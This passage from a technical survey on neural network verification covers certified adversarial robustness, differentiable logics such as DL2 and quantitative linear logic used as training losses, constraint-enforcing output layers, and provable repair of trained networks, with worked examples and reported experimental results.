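The loss of accuracy is large by any of these measures. The same network reaches 91.27% natural accuracy with ordinary training. Adversarial training lowers this to 88.67% at 2/255 and 78.71% at 8/255, and MTL-IBP lowers it to about 79% and 54%. At 8/255, the MTL-IBP network mislabels nearly half of unaltered photographs, so it is of little practical use regardless of what a verifier can prove about the rest.

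Some images may be inherently hard to certify. Mao and colleagues compared six training methods on MNIST at ε = 0.3 and found 452 of the 10,000 test digits that none of the six resulting classifiers could certify. If the classifiers' failures had been independent, the expected number would have been zero.

### Learning from a teacher that cannot be certified

Two groups in 2026 used adversarially trained classifiers as teachers because they are more accurate, though almost impossible to certify. De Palma's method, CC-Dist, trains a student with an expressive loss and an extra term that pulls its internal features towards the teacher's. Over six runs at 2/255, the student averaged 81.59% natural and 64.43% certified accuracy, against 79.83% and 63.51% without the teacher. At 8/255, natural accuracy rose by about a point, to 55.18%, and certified accuracy hardly changed.

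*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) proposed AD-CERT, which uses the teacher's output probabilities instead of its features. The student learns to give an attacked image the same probabilities that the teacher gives the clean one, while an ordinary IBP loss keeps the student certifiable. AD-CERT reached 79.21% natural and 65.08% certified accuracy at 2/255, and 53.69% natural and 35.84% certified accuracy at 8/255. Both certified accuracies are the highest for ReLU networks in the paper's comparison.

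The lead over older methods is small. AD-CERT leads Kaulen and colleagues' retuned MTL-IBP by 0.54 points at 2/255, and they treat only differences above 0.5 points as meaningful because repeated training runs vary by about that much. On TinyImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, the retuned MTL-IBP certifies 30.67% of the images and AD-CERT 28.19%, at nearly the same natural accuracy. The teacher methods might improve just as much with the same search, so it is too early to rank the two groups.

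SortNet, a different kind of network, is built to limit how much its output can change when its input changes. Melis and colleagues list it at 54.84% natural and 40.39% certified accuracy at 8/255, well above every ReLU network, but its certified accuracy at 2/255 is only 56.94%. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limitations at the larger radius, and better tuning alone seems unlikely to close the gap of almost five points.

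### What a certificate protects against

Much of this work was originally meant to defend against attackers. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) argues that certificates do not yet provide that security and may amount to "security theater". A certificate shows that every input near the one received gets the same label, but not that the label is right or that nobody has tampered with the input, since a manipulated image can also be certified. Certified accuracy avoids this problem only because test images come with correct labels, which a system in use does not have. Certificates can also help attackers by showing them where not to search.

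Part of this argument has a good answer. Suppose a verifier proves that the network gives the same label to every image whose colour values each differ from the received image's by at most ε. If an attacker changed no colour value by more than ε, the original image is one of these, so the network would have given it the same label. The label may still be wrong, but not because of the attack. Cullen and colleagues accept that the guarantee holds against such an attacker.

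A harder objection to answer is that real attackers need not respect that limit. Changing one pixel drastically or rotating the picture slightly can take an image outside the box, even if a person would hardly notice. The radii are also small, and Cullen and colleagues point out that imperceptible changes are often possible beyond them. Accidental changes can also fall outside the box. Mao and colleagues tested MNIST classifiers on 15 kinds of image corruption and found that certified training improved on ordinary training for most of them but failed on changes in brightness.

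Cullen and colleagues agree in principle that partial protection is better than none, but they expect users who hear the word "guarantee" to neglect other defences. They also reject the view that explaining the limits can wait because today's users are experts. Their warning about users is plausible, though they offer no study of how people respond to certificates. The narrower technical conclusion is that a certificate is useful evidence when the box matches the changes one is worried about, and that nobody has shown such a match for most attacks on images.

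### Requirements other than robustness

IBP can be used for properties other than robustness. Gowal and colleagues stated their method for any linear inequality on the outputs over a box of inputs, such as the ceiling on the two-weight network's output. ART trained ACAS Xu networks on bounds for safety properties, and other researchers have trained controllers on bounds to prove stability or safety over time.

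For small networks, though, counterexamples can be a better training signal than bounds. Wei, Jia and colleagues, in *Building Verified Neural Networks for Computer Systems with Ouroboros* (2023), trained networks for five jobs inside databases, operating systems and other software. One is a learned index, which predicts where a database stores the record with a given key. For any key between two neighbouring stored keys K₁ and K₂, the specification requires

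position(K₁) − 1000 ≤ f(key) ≤ position(K₂) + 1000.

This covers keys that are not in the database, and no training set could list all of those.

Ouroboros trains a network, verifies it, and adds any counterexamples to the training data for the next round. It collects several counterexamples from each verifier call and samples more points around them. Before running the verifier again, it tests the new network on old counterexamples and returns it to training if it fails. The memory-management network passed verification after 25 seconds, compared with 175 seconds for a plain loop of training and verification. Wei and colleagues also tried a loss similar to CROWN-IBP on a larger learned index. It had not produced a verified network after 24 hours, while training on counterexamples succeeded in 4 hours. This single comparison used a network with one input, where counterexamples are easy to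 find and cover the input space well, so it is weak evidence about how the methods compare on images.

Two of the five jobs require monotonicity. For example, a longer queue of requests to a storage drive must never lower the predicted delay. This property compares the network's outputs on two inputs, but Ouroboros can check it by bounding the slope over a single box of inputs. In the two-weight network with a ≥ 0, the slope is w where the second ReLU is off and w − a where it is on, so it lies between w − a and w. For w = 1 and a = 0.5, the lower limit is 0.5, which proves that f increases everywhere. If the lower limit is negative and the upper limit is positive, Ouroboros splits the box and tries again.

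These networks lost almost no accuracy to verification. The storage predictor went from 96.1% to 97.7% on ordinary test data, and the network that estimates the size of database queries went from 88.9% to 88.0%. The loss was much larger on CIFAR-10, and the specifications probably explain much of the difference. The specifications for these networks cover at most 13 inputs and describe properties the task already has, so they rarely conflict with the data. But the verified networks were not always worth using. A conventional learned index made of simple linear models had a maximum error of 8 positions, against 906 for the verified network, and answered a single query thousands of times faster.

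Some counterexamples come without a correct output. If a specification requires an output below 10, a network output of 20 is wrong, but the specification doesn't determine the right one. Wei and colleagues then train on the loss max(f(x) − 10, 0), which falls as the output approaches the permitted range. A single inequality is easy to turn into a loss, but a formula with "and", "or" and "implies" needs rules for combining the losses for its parts.

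## Turning logical formulas into loss functions: from DL2 to quantitative linear logic

A differentiable logic supplies such rules, turning a formula into a function of the network's outputs that gradient descent can minimise. It computes the value of a compound formula from the values of its parts, so software can translate a formula of any length. Below, ⟦A⟧ stands for the number a logic assigns to formula A.

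DL2, short for Deep Learning with Differentiable Logics, was one of the first such logics designed for neural networks. Fischer and colleagues introduced it in 2019. Its values run from 0, which means true, up to infinity, and its main rules are

⟦a ≤ b⟧ = max(a − b, 0),

⟦A and B⟧ = ⟦A⟧ + ⟦B⟧,

⟦A or B⟧ = ⟦A⟧ · ⟦B⟧.

A sum of two nonnegative numbers is zero only if both are zero, and a product is zero if either factor is. DL2 has no rule for "not", so it rewrites the formula until "not" applies only to single comparisons, and then replaces "not (a ≤ b)", for example, with "b < a".

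Fuzzy logics are much older and use degrees of truth between 0 (false) and 1 (true). A training procedure can minimise 1 minus the degree of truth. The table compares DL2 with two fuzzy logics, where x and y are the values of A and B.

| | DL2 | Gödel logic | Product logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, false | 0, ∞ | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| A and B | x + y | min(x, y) | xy |
| A or B | xy | max(x, y) | x + y − xy |
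| not A | rewritten as a comparison | 1 − x | 1 − x |

The textbook negation in Gödel and product logic gives 1 if x is 0, and 0 for every other x. Its graph is flat except for one jump, so gradient descent can't use it, and implementations often substitute 1 − x. Fuzzy logics also need to map comparisons to values from 0 to 1. For positive a and b, *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* translates a ≤ b as 1 − max((a − b)/(a + b), 0), which gives "1 ≤ 0.8" a truth value of about 0.89.

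These rules allow requirements that a single inequality cannot express. Suppose an image classifier has separate classes for man, woman, boy, girl and baby. Mistaking a man for a boy is less serious than mistaking him for a bicycle, so one might require the total probability s of the five classes to be either very low or very high, say s ≤ 0.05 or s ≥ 0.95. At s = 0.6, the DL2 loss is 0.55 · 0.35 = 0.1925. Its slope in s is 1 − 2s = −0.2, so gradient descent raises s towards 0.95, whereas it would lower s if s were below 0.5.

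### Zero loss without a proof

For the two-weight network f(x) = w·ReLU(x) − a·ReLU(x − 0.5) and the constraint f(x) ≤ 0.8, DL2 gives the loss max(f(x) − 0.8, 0). With weights (w, a) = (1, 0), the loss at the worst input, x = 1, is 0.2, and its gradient in (w, a) is (1, −0.5). Two gradient descent steps of size 0.1 change the weights to (0.8, 0.1), where f(1) = 0.75. The loss and its gradient are now zero, so only the data influence the weights.

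In this case the ceiling holds on all of [0, 1]. But with the weights (−1, −4), PGD started at x = 0.3 ends at x = 0 and misses the violation at x = 1. The DL2 loss and its gradient are also zero at x = 0, so a loss of zero means only that PGD found no violation.

DL2 can also stop the search from finding violations. In the first example of PGD, the search increased f itself and moved from x = 0.6 to x = 1. Using the DL2 loss instead keeps the search at x = 0.6. The output there is 0.6, which satisfies the ceiling, so the loss is zero there and at all nearby points, and PGD has no slope to follow. Flinkow and Monahan (2026), in *Machine Learning with Verifiable Guarantees*, proposed replacing max(z, 0) with softplus, log(1 + eᶻ), a smooth curve that rises everywhere. The search then climbs from 0.6 to 1. Softplus doesn't help with the weights (−1, −4), where the slope at x = 0.3 leads away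 from the violation.

### From single points to regions

Researchers were putting logic into loss functions before DL2. In 2016, Serafini and d'Avila Garcez described Logic Tensor Networks, which give formulas fuzzy degrees of truth. Two years later, Xu and colleagues proposed the semantic loss, which treats the network's outputs as probabilities and penalises those that make the formula unlikely to be true. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (2020) found this loss similar to one based on product logic, and suggested that the two share many practical problems.

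Product logic and exact probability can give different values. Suppose exactly one of two outputs must be true, and each has probability 0.5. The probability that exactly one is true is 0.5, but product logic translates the formula "(A or B) and (not A or not B)" into 0.75 · 0.75 = 0.5625, because it multiplies the two halves as if they were independent. The exact probability is harder to compute, and the work can grow exponentially with the size of the formula, so implementations first compile the formula into a form that makes the calculation manageable.

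With weights (1, 0), the DL2 loss for the ceiling is zero at all four training examples, so evaluating it only there would change nothing. Combining the logic with PGD, as in adversarial training, extends the requirement to a region. For a specification "P implies Q", the training objective is

minimise over θ: the average over examples (x̂, ŷ) of [ loss(f_θ(x̂), ŷ) + λ · max over x in the box of ⟦Q⟧(f_θ(x)) ].

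P determines the box, the logic translates Q into a loss, and PGD approximates the maximum. λ sets how much weight the requirement gets relative to the data. *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* (Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan, 2023) found that λ was difficult to tune and strongly affected the results. In their 2026 experiments, Flinkow and colleagues adjusted λ during training so that the gradient of the logical term was always half as large as that of the data term. This makes comparisons fairer, since a logic no longer performs worse just because its gradients are small.

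### Why no rule for "and" has every desirable property

Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020) studied rules for "and" in a differentiable version of signal temporal logic, a language for requirements about behaviour over time. Their set of rules goes by the name STL in this literature. They wanted "and" to have three properties:

- Idempotent: "A and A" has the same value as A, so repeating a requirement changes nothing.
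- Associative: "(A and B) and C" has the same value as "A and (B and C)", so grouping doesn't matter.
- Shadow-lifting: making either part a little truer always makes the whole truer, so each part has a strictly positive effect on the gradient.

They proved that no rule has all three. A short argument shows why, if we write x∧y for the combined value and take shadow-lifting to apply everywhere. Associativity and idempotence give

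x∧(x∧y) = (x∧x)∧y = x∧y.

Shadow-lifting means that x∧z strictly increases with z, so different values of z give different values of x∧z. Hence x∧y = y. The same argument applied to the first argument of ∧ gives x∧y = x. Then x = y for every pair of values, which is impossible.

The minimum, Gödel's rule for "and", is idempotent and associative but not shadow-lifting. For losses, where lower means truer, the corresponding rule is the maximum. Suppose the two-weight network must satisfy f(1) ≤ 0.8 and f(0.5) ≤ 0.4. With weights (1, 0), it exceeds these limits by 0.2 and 0.1. The maximum is 0.2, with gradient (1, −0.5), and the limit at x = 0.5 has no effect on training until its excess becomes the larger one. DL2 adds the two losses and gets the gradient (1.5, −0.5), to which both limits contribute. But DL2 isn't idempotent, so writing the same requirement twice doubles its contribution to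 the loss. Product logic isn't idempotent either. STL's "and" is idempotent but not associative, so it has to combine a whole list of requirements at once.

It is easy to make mistakes about which logic has which property. *Taming Differentiable Logics with Coq Formalisation* (2024) formalised several of these logics in a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof, and *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics* extended that work to seven. Formalising the logics revealed errors in earlier work by some of the same researchers, who had assumed without proof that their fuzzy comparisons stayed between 0 and 1. The original proof that STL is shadow-lifting was also incomplete. To finish it, the researchers had to add a general version of L'Hôpital's rule, a standard theorem about limits, to the proof assistant's library. They concluded that product logic and DL2 were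 the most promising logics for combining good algebraic laws, shadow-lifting and a sound system of formal proof.

### Quantitative linear logic

Quantitative linear logic (QLL) also gives up idempotence, but lets the user decide by how much. Capucci, Atkey and colleagues (2026), in *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic*, developed the theory, and Flinkow and colleagues tested it in training. Its values cover the whole real line, and lower means truer. With x and y for the values of A and B, the rules are

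⟦a ≤ b⟧ = a − b,

⟦not A⟧ = −x,

⟦A and B⟧ = (1/p) · log(e^{px} + e^{py}),

⟦A or B⟧ = −(1/p) · log(e^{−px} + e^{−py}).

The last two are versions of log-sum-exp, a smooth approximation to the maximum or minimum. The positive number p is called the hardness. As p grows, "and" approaches the maximum of the two losses and "or" approaches the minimum.

In the example with two limits, the excesses are 0.2 and 0.1. For p = 5, "and" gives 0.295, and the gradient is a weighted average with 62% of the weight on the larger excess and 38% on the smaller. For p = 100, the value is almost exactly 0.2 and the larger excess gets practically all the weight, though the smaller one still has some influence at any finite p.

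The drawback is that if A has the value x, "A and A" has the value x + (log 2)/p instead of x. At p = 5 the difference is about 0.14, enough to change the sign of a loss. If two requirements both hold with a value of −0.05, their soft "and" is +0.09. More seriously, if both parts of an "or" fail with a value of 0.1, the soft "or" is −0.04, which wrongly indicates that the formula holds. So when a formula contains "or", a negative soft loss doesn't guarantee that the formula holds even at that one input. Flinkow and colleagues proved that the sign is reliable in the limit of infinite p, where the value is at most 0 exactly when the formula holds.

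The name comes from linear logic, which Jean-Yves Girard introduced in 1987. It treats statements as resources that one can't freely copy, so "A and A" need not equal A. Linear logic has a second kind of "and" for combining independent resources, and in QLL this is ordinary addition. Addition distributes over the log-sum-exp "and", as the laws of linear logic require. Flinkow and colleagues also argue that QLL losses fit well with the usual loss for classifiers, which is itself a sum over independent predictions.

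Unlike the DL2 loss, the QLL loss still has a nonzero gradient once a requirement holds. With weights (0.8, 0.1), the QLL loss for the ceiling at x = 1 is 0.75 − 0.8 = −0.05, and its gradient is still (1, −0.5). Training therefore keeps lowering f(1) until the gradient of the data loss balances that of the QLL loss. This should leave a safety margin, which makes a proof easier, but it can reduce accuracy.

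### What the value of a loss means

Fischer and colleagues proved that the DL2 loss is zero exactly when the formula holds. This is a form of adequacy, meaning a match between low loss and satisfaction, but Capucci and colleagues consider it of little use. In practice the loss rarely reaches exactly zero, and the theorem does not distinguish a loss of 0.001 from one of 100, so it can't explain why reducing the loss should bring a network closer to satisfying the formula.

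They instead treat satisfaction as a matter of degree, and define the degree to which a network satisfies a formula φ at an input as e^{−⟦φ⟧}. For the ceiling at x = 1, this degree is 0.82 with weights (1, 0), 0.93 after one training step and 1.05 after two. It exceeds 1 exactly when f(1) is below 0.8.

They then made proofs a matter of degree as well. Each output of the network becomes an axiom with a numerical strength, and each rule of inference determines the strength of its conclusion from the strengths of its premises. The provability of a formula is the greatest strength that any proof of it can reach. The adequacy theorem states that, for every hardness p, provability equals the degree of satisfaction, which is defined as e^{−⟦φ⟧}. Every value of the loss therefore has a logical meaning, and reducing the loss makes the formula more provable. Bailitis and colleagues have since formalised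 the proof system in the proof assistant Rocq (formerly Coq).

The theorem covers formulas built with "and", "or", "not" and "implies" at one fixed input. It also covers "for all" over a finite list, such as the ten classes of a classifier, because that is a long "and". It doesn't cover "for all x in the box", the part of a specification that makes verification hard. Training leaves that part to PGD, outside the logic. With the weights (−1, −4), the formula correctly gets a high degree of satisfaction at x = 0, but this gives no information about x = 1. Capucci and colleagues plan to add such quantifiers, possibly by treating them as averages over the region. Flinkow and colleagues acknowledge that they currently have no bound that would let a user infer from the loss on test data that the exact specification is satisfied.

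### When attacks fail and proofs fail too

The evidence that these losses help verification is therefore experimental. In *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning with Logical Constraints* (2025), Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan trained MNIST classifiers to keep the correct digit's score above a threshold under any change of up to ε = 0.4 per pixel. With DL2, the attack found no violation on any test image. They then ran the verifier Marabou on 500 random images for up to 30 seconds each. It proved the property for 73 and refuted it for 283, so the attack had missed a counterexample on more than half of the images. With a fuzzy logic, the attack again found nothing, and Marabou proved the property for only 27 images. The published rates of 20.51% and 9.22% exclude timeouts, and the rates over all 500 images are 14.6% and 5.4%. At ε = 0.2, Marabou proved the property for about three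 quarters of the images with either logic, but for only three images without logical training.

The 2026 experiments compared QLL with DL2, STL and four fuzzy logics: Gödel, product, Łukasiewicz and Yager. Flinkow and colleagues used small convolutional networks so that Marabou could handle them, repeated each experiment with five random seeds, and did not tune the settings separately for each logic. They used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes and shoes) and a new set of 340 photographs of dice. Each photograph shows three faces of a die, and the network has to identify them. Opposite faces can't both be visible, so the network should never predict both. A stricter version of this constraint requires it to predict exactly one face from each opposite pair.

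The table gives the percentage of test cases that Marabou verified, as the mean and standard deviation over the five runs. STL and QLL both use a hardness of 5. The last column gives accuracy on unaltered images, first with ordinary training and then with QLL.

| Requirement | Ordinary | DL2 | STL | QLL | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: correct digit scores highest, ε = 0.2 | 0.0 | 10.4 ± 21.6 | 0.0 | 46.0 ± 23.2 | 97.6 → 96.1 |
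| MNIST: correct score stays above a threshold, ε = 0.1 | 2.0 ± 1.9 | 24.2 ± 10.3 | 93.4 ± 9.4 | 93.4 ± 9.4 | 97.6 → 97.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST: no confusion of clothing and footwear, ε = 0.1 | 19.0 ± 0.0 | 31.0 ± 19.0 | 25.8 ± 11.9 | 87.2 ± 12.3 | 87.4 → 85.2 |
| Dice: never two opposite faces, ε = 4/255 | 12.4 ± 12.1 | 13.5 ± 16.2 | 73.5 ± 19.0 | 69.7 ± 17.4 | 83.8 → 82.9 |
| Dice: exactly one of each opposite pair, ε = 4/255 | 6.2 ± 6.2 | 3.2 ± 3.0 | 10.6 ± 9.1 | 14.7 ± 10.3 | 83.8 → 82.5 |

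On the first requirement, all four fuzzy logics scored 0%, even though attacks had failed on 92% to 95% of the test images. The attacks were weak because they used the same logic as the training, with the same flat regions. When Flinkow and colleagues attacked the Gödel-trained networks with a QLL loss, the share of images without a violation fell from 94.7% to 0.3%. For the DL2-trained networks, it fell from 70.4% to 23.1%. Testing a network with the loss it was trained on can therefore be badly misleading.

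The second requirement helps explain the improvement because it is a single comparison, so STL and QLL give exactly the same loss, and DL2 differs only in setting negative values to zero. That difference lowers the verified share from 93.4% to 24.2%. For requirements of this kind, using a loss that keeps falling as the property holds by a wider margin seems to matter far more than anything about linear logic. The rules for "and" must also matter, since the verified share on the first requirement was zero with STL and nearly half with QLL. It is less clear which feature of those rules is responsible, but it is probably not closeness to the exact maximum, because QLL did better on the clothing requirement with p = 1 (97.4%) than with p = 5.

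Good theoretical properties did not reliably lead to good results. Product logic, one of the two candidates that the formalisation had favoured, did no better than the other fuzzy logics. Łukasiewicz logic had been the most consistent of three fuzzy logics in the 2025 comparison, which averaged the truth values of ten formulas that should always be true. It scored 0.93 out of 1, compared with 0.60 for Gödel logic, but training with either one produced no verified results on the first MNIST requirement.

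Flinkow and colleagues state that QLL verifies substantially more than every competitor on every requirement they tested. The table doesn't support that for STL, which ties with QLL on the second requirement and is slightly ahead on the fourth. With the best hardness for each, the two are nearly equal on the fourth too, at 82.4% for STL and 82.9% for QLL. The results also call for caution because some of the spreads are large. A result of 46.0 ± 23.2 over five runs means that some networks were much easier to verify than others, and Marabou left another 30% of those cases undecided. The dice test set has only 68 photographs, so each accounts for 1.5 percentage points.

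QLL reduces accuracy by at most about two points, much less than training on a verifier's bounds does on CIFAR-10, but QLL was tested on much easier images with tiny networks. Performance fell further in other experiments. With an early version of QLL, which Flinkow and Monahan presented two months before the QLL paper, all the dice images were verified at ε = 4/255, but accuracy fell from 85.8% to 78.9%. In a controller for a gliding drone, training with DL2 raised the share of random inputs that satisfied a safety rule from 0% to 100%, but the typical error on the data more than tripled.

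Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan suggested certified training as the next step. It is compatible with DL2 because raising the loss of any single comparison never lowers a DL2 loss. If training used a verifier's upper bound on each comparison's loss, instead of the loss at one attacked input, the result would be an upper bound on the logical loss over the whole box, and a total of zero would prove that the formula holds there. But the bounds could still be loose. With weights (1, 0.5), for example, the IBP bound of 1 would give a DL2 loss of 0.2, although the two-weight network already satisfies the ceiling. Even with tight bounds, training might not bring the loss to zero.

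## Networks built, repaired or written to satisfy a specification

When gradient descent can't bring a logical loss to zero, an engineer has other ways to satisfy the specification. They can add an output layer that makes violations impossible, solve for a small change to a trained network's weights, or have a language model write the weights from a description of the task.

Models trained on data alone can fail badly even on obvious requirements. *Machine Learning with Requirements* (Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues) describes ROAD-R, a set of driving videos with 41 possible labels and 243 logical requirements on how they combine, such as that a traffic light can't be both red and green. At least 89% of the predictions from six leading video models broke at least one requirement, whatever score threshold was used to assign labels. Some labels in the training data also break requirements,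 so even a perfect fit to the data would not have eliminated the violations.

### Output layers that exclude violations

CCN+ (Coherent-by-Construction Network+) is a layer for logical requirements like these. *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity* (2026) describes how it works. Before training, software puts the labels in a fixed order and turns each requirement into a rule whose conclusion comes later in the order than its conditions. If red comes before green, "not red or not green" becomes "if red, then not green". Whenever the network runs, the layer goes through the labels in order and adjusts each label's score to satisfy its rules.

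Suppose the layer caps the later score at 1 minus the earlier one, and a label counts if it scores above 0.5. If the network gives red 0.9 and green 0.6, and red comes first, the layer lowers green to 0.1 and the light is classified as red. If green comes first, it keeps its 0.6, red falls to 0.4, and the light is classified as green. Both results satisfy the requirement, so whoever chooses the order also chooses which label takes priority when the two conflict.

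The layer in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2022) needs no such order because it works with whole combinations of labels. It gives forbidden combinations a probability of zero and rescales the others to add up to 1. If red and green start with independent probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, forbidding them from occurring together leaves 0.78 for red alone, 0.13 for green alone and 0.09 for neither. With 41 labels there are about two trillion combinations, so software first compiles the requirements into a compact circuit, much as it does for the semantic loss.

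Neither layer ensures that a label means what it should. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) points out that several mappings from concepts to labels can satisfy the same constraints. For example, a detector that calls every red light green and every green light red still satisfies the constraint that it never report both at once.

For numerical outputs, the layer can be a short formula. Take a single constraint c(x)·f(x) ≤ b(x), where c(x) gives each output a coefficient and both c and b may depend on the input. Researchers in control were already using the layer

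f(x) − c(x)/‖c(x)‖² · ReLU( c(x)·f(x) − b(x) )

before Min and Azizan (2024), in *HardNet*, extended it to several constraints. The ReLU term is the amount by which the output breaks the constraint, and the layer subtracts just enough to remove it. For example, if the first of two outputs must be at least as large as the second, the layer changes (3, 5) to (4, 4).

For the two-weight network f(x) = w·ReLU(x) − a·ReLU(x − 0.5) and the ceiling of 0.8, c is 1 and b is 0.8, so the new output is

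f(x) − ReLU(f(x) − 0.8) = min(f(x), 0.8).

With weights (w, a) = (1, 0), this network fits all four training examples exactly and satisfies the ceiling everywhere. The ceiling reduced accuracy before because the graph could bend only at x = 0.5, and the new layer adds a bend where f reaches 0.8. The network also satisfies the ceiling with any other weights. For example, with (−1, −4), the output at x = 1 is now 0.8 instead of 1, which was the violation PGD missed.

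HardNet's formula for several constraints moves the value of each violated constraint exactly to its limit and leaves the values of the others unchanged. For every input, some output must satisfy all the constraints. The constraints must also be linearly independent, so there can be no more of them than there are outputs, though each can have both a lower and an upper limit. Min and Azizan proved that if plain networks can approximate a function that satisfies the constraints, networks with the HardNet layer can too. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find the right weights.

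In one experiment, networks learned from 50 points in the middle of an interval and were tested on the whole interval, where their output had to avoid certain regions. The mean squared error was 0.16 with HardNet, 1.85 with a plain network and 2.36 with a penalty for violations. The constraints here carried information about parts of the function that the data did not cover. In another experiment, networks learned to solve optimisation problems with 100 variables and 100 constraints. HardNet met every constraint and came within about 1.3% of the conventional solver's result, taking 7 milliseconds compared with the solver's 1.2 seconds.

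But the layer can block gradients during training. With weights (1, 0), the output at x = 1 is 0.8, and small changes to w or a don't affect it. If the data included an example at x = 1 with a target of 0.7, its error would produce no gradient. The layer is present throughout training, unlike a shield, which overrides the actions of a trained agent. The weights can therefore adapt to the layer, but only through inputs or directions in which the output still responds.

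### Which constraints a layer can enforce

A layer of this kind can handle many specifications of the form "for all x, P(x) implies Q(f(x))". It checks whether the input satisfies P and, if so, corrects any output that violates Q. The correction is simplest if the permitted outputs form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two permitted outputs stays inside the set. Linear inequalities joined by "and" always give a convex set. For other convex sets, the layer can solve a small optimisation problem each time it runs.

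Constraints that contain "or" are usually not convex. For example, the earlier requirement was that the total probability s of the five classes for people be at most 0.05 or at least 0.95. Moving s to the nearest permitted value sends 0.49 to 0.05 and 0.51 to 0.95, so a tiny change in the network's output can cause a large change in the corrected value. Flinkow and colleagues list two newer layers for non-convex constraints, the Disjunctive Refinement Layer and the Probabilistic Algebraic Layer.

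Constraints that relate several inputs are harder for a different reason. A layer can enforce the ceiling one input at a time, even though the ceiling covers a whole interval. Local robustness requires f(x) to be close to f(x̂) for every x near x̂, so the outputs permitted at x depend on the network's output at x̂, but the layer receives only x at test time. To make the network robust around every possible input, the layer would have to coordinate the outputs at infinitely many pairs of points.

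Sometimes the way the weights are defined can guarantee a property. The two-weight network has slopes w and w − a. If training adjusts two other numbers, u and v, and sets w = u² and a = u² − v², these slopes become u² and v². Neither can be negative, so the output never decreases as x grows, and the network can still represent every nondecreasing function it could before. SortNet's guarantee also comes from its structure. But each property needs its own construction, and an engineer who already has a trained network may not want to start again.

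### Repairing one layer with a linear program

Repair methods start with a trained network and search for a small change that removes its violations. This is difficult because a weight before a ReLU has two effects. If the threshold of 0.5 in the two-weight network were adjustable, changing it would move the bend in the graph and change the values beyond it. In deeper networks, these effects make it NP-hard to find the smallest repair of even one layer.

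Changing a network's weights can change both which ReLUs are on and the output computed for a given on-off pattern. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) separates these effects by running two copies of the network. The first copy keeps the original weights and determines only which ReLUs are on. The second copy uses that on-off pattern to compute the output, and the repair changes the weights in one of its layers. Because the repair doesn't affect the pattern, the output at each input is a linear function of the weight changes. A requirement such as "this image must get label 3" then becomes a set of linear inequalities, and solving a linear program either gives the smallest change that satisfies them all or proves that no change to that layer can.

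The method also works for regions of inputs. The repair keeps the boundaries between the function's linear pieces fixed, and a linear function that satisfies linear inequalities at the corners of a piece satisfies them on the whole piece. In the two-weight network, the corners are the same three points that decide whether the ceiling holds. Weights (1, 0) break the ceiling only at x = 1, where f(1) = w − 0.5a, so the changes must satisfy Δw − 0.5Δa ≤ −0.2. Which repair is smallest depends on how one measures size. Sotoudeh and Thakur used the sum of the absolute changes or the largest single change, since a linear program can minimise either. Minimising Euclidean distance takes a quadratic program.

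| What the method minimises | Repaired (w, a) | Squared error on the data |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute changes | (0.8, 0) | 0.0350 |
| Euclidean distance | (0.84, 0.08) | 0.0276 |
| Largest single change | (13/15, 2/15) | 0.0233 |
| Error on the data | (16/15, 8/15) | 0.0083 |

All four repairs reach exactly 0.8 at x = 1. The first three keep the weights close to the originals, but their errors are about three to four times as large as necessary. A small change in the weights is only a rough stand-in for a small change in behaviour.

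Sotoudeh and Thakur tested the method on SqueezeNet, an image classifier with 727,626 weights. Before repair, it labelled 93.6% of ordinary photographs from nine classes correctly, but only 18.6% of 752 unusually difficult ones. They tried to repair each of ten layers separately so that the network would label all 752 correctly. Seven layers had a solution, two provably had none, and the solver ran out of time on one. The best repair took less than nine minutes and lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 5.3 percentage points. Fine-tuning all the weights by gradient descent also made the network label all 752 correctly, but took over an hour and lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by at least 13.4 points.

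In a second experiment, the repair had to cover every point on 100 lines, each running from a clean handwritten digit to a foggy version of it. Repairing the second layer raised accuracy on other foggy digits from 19.5% to 62.4% and lowered accuracy on clean digits by 2.4 points. The better of two fine-tuning runs raised accuracy on foggy digits to 79.5% and lowered it on clean ones by 3.2 points. The other run lowered accuracy on clean digits by 31.4 points. So fine-tuning can generalise better if its settings happen to suit the task, but it doesn't prove that the network meets the specification at every point on the lines.

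They also repaired the ACAS Xu network that violates φ8. Finding the corners was practical only in two dimensions, so they repaired ten flat slices of the five-dimensional input region. This took 21 seconds, and all 5,466 correct test points outside the slices stayed correct. Of 5,466 counterexamples outside the slices, 290 remained, so the repaired network still violates φ8. It is also no longer an ordinary ReLU network, and its output can jump at a boundary where the original network's output only changed slope.

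### Larger networks and pairs of inputs

Later methods are designed to keep repairs local or to extend repair to other networks and requirements. *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2021) adds patches for individual linear regions of a ReLU network, so that a repair has little effect elsewhere.

Provable repair of transformers, the networks behind modern language models, had previously been limited to the final layer. For a yes-or-no task, that layer has only two rows of weights, too few to satisfy many new constraints at once. *WARP* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead changes the layer before it. The researchers approximate the effect of a small change as linear, solve a quadratic program, and repeat from the new weights until every repaired example has the right label by a set margin. They then confirm the result by checking the actual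 network. On two text classifiers, all the repaired examples became correct and all the examples they had chosen to protect stayed correct. Each repaired example also comes with a radius within which its label can't change, but the radius applies to the numbers entering the repaired layer, so it doesn't show which changes to the words are safe.

*Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader form of the earlier requirement that applicants who differ only in gender get the same decision. The broader form covers other protected attributes and allows people to differ slightly in other ways too. For each applicant in the repair set, the method uses IBP to bound the network's internal features over the whole group of similar people, and trains the earlier layers to narrow those bounds. It then uses a mixed-integer program to find new last-layer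 weights that make the network either accept everyone in the group or refuse everyone. A mixed-integer program can express this either-or condition because some of its variables must be whole numbers. The proof covers the groups in the repair set. Over the entire input space, unfairness fell by 93% on average, compared with 73% for the best earlier method.

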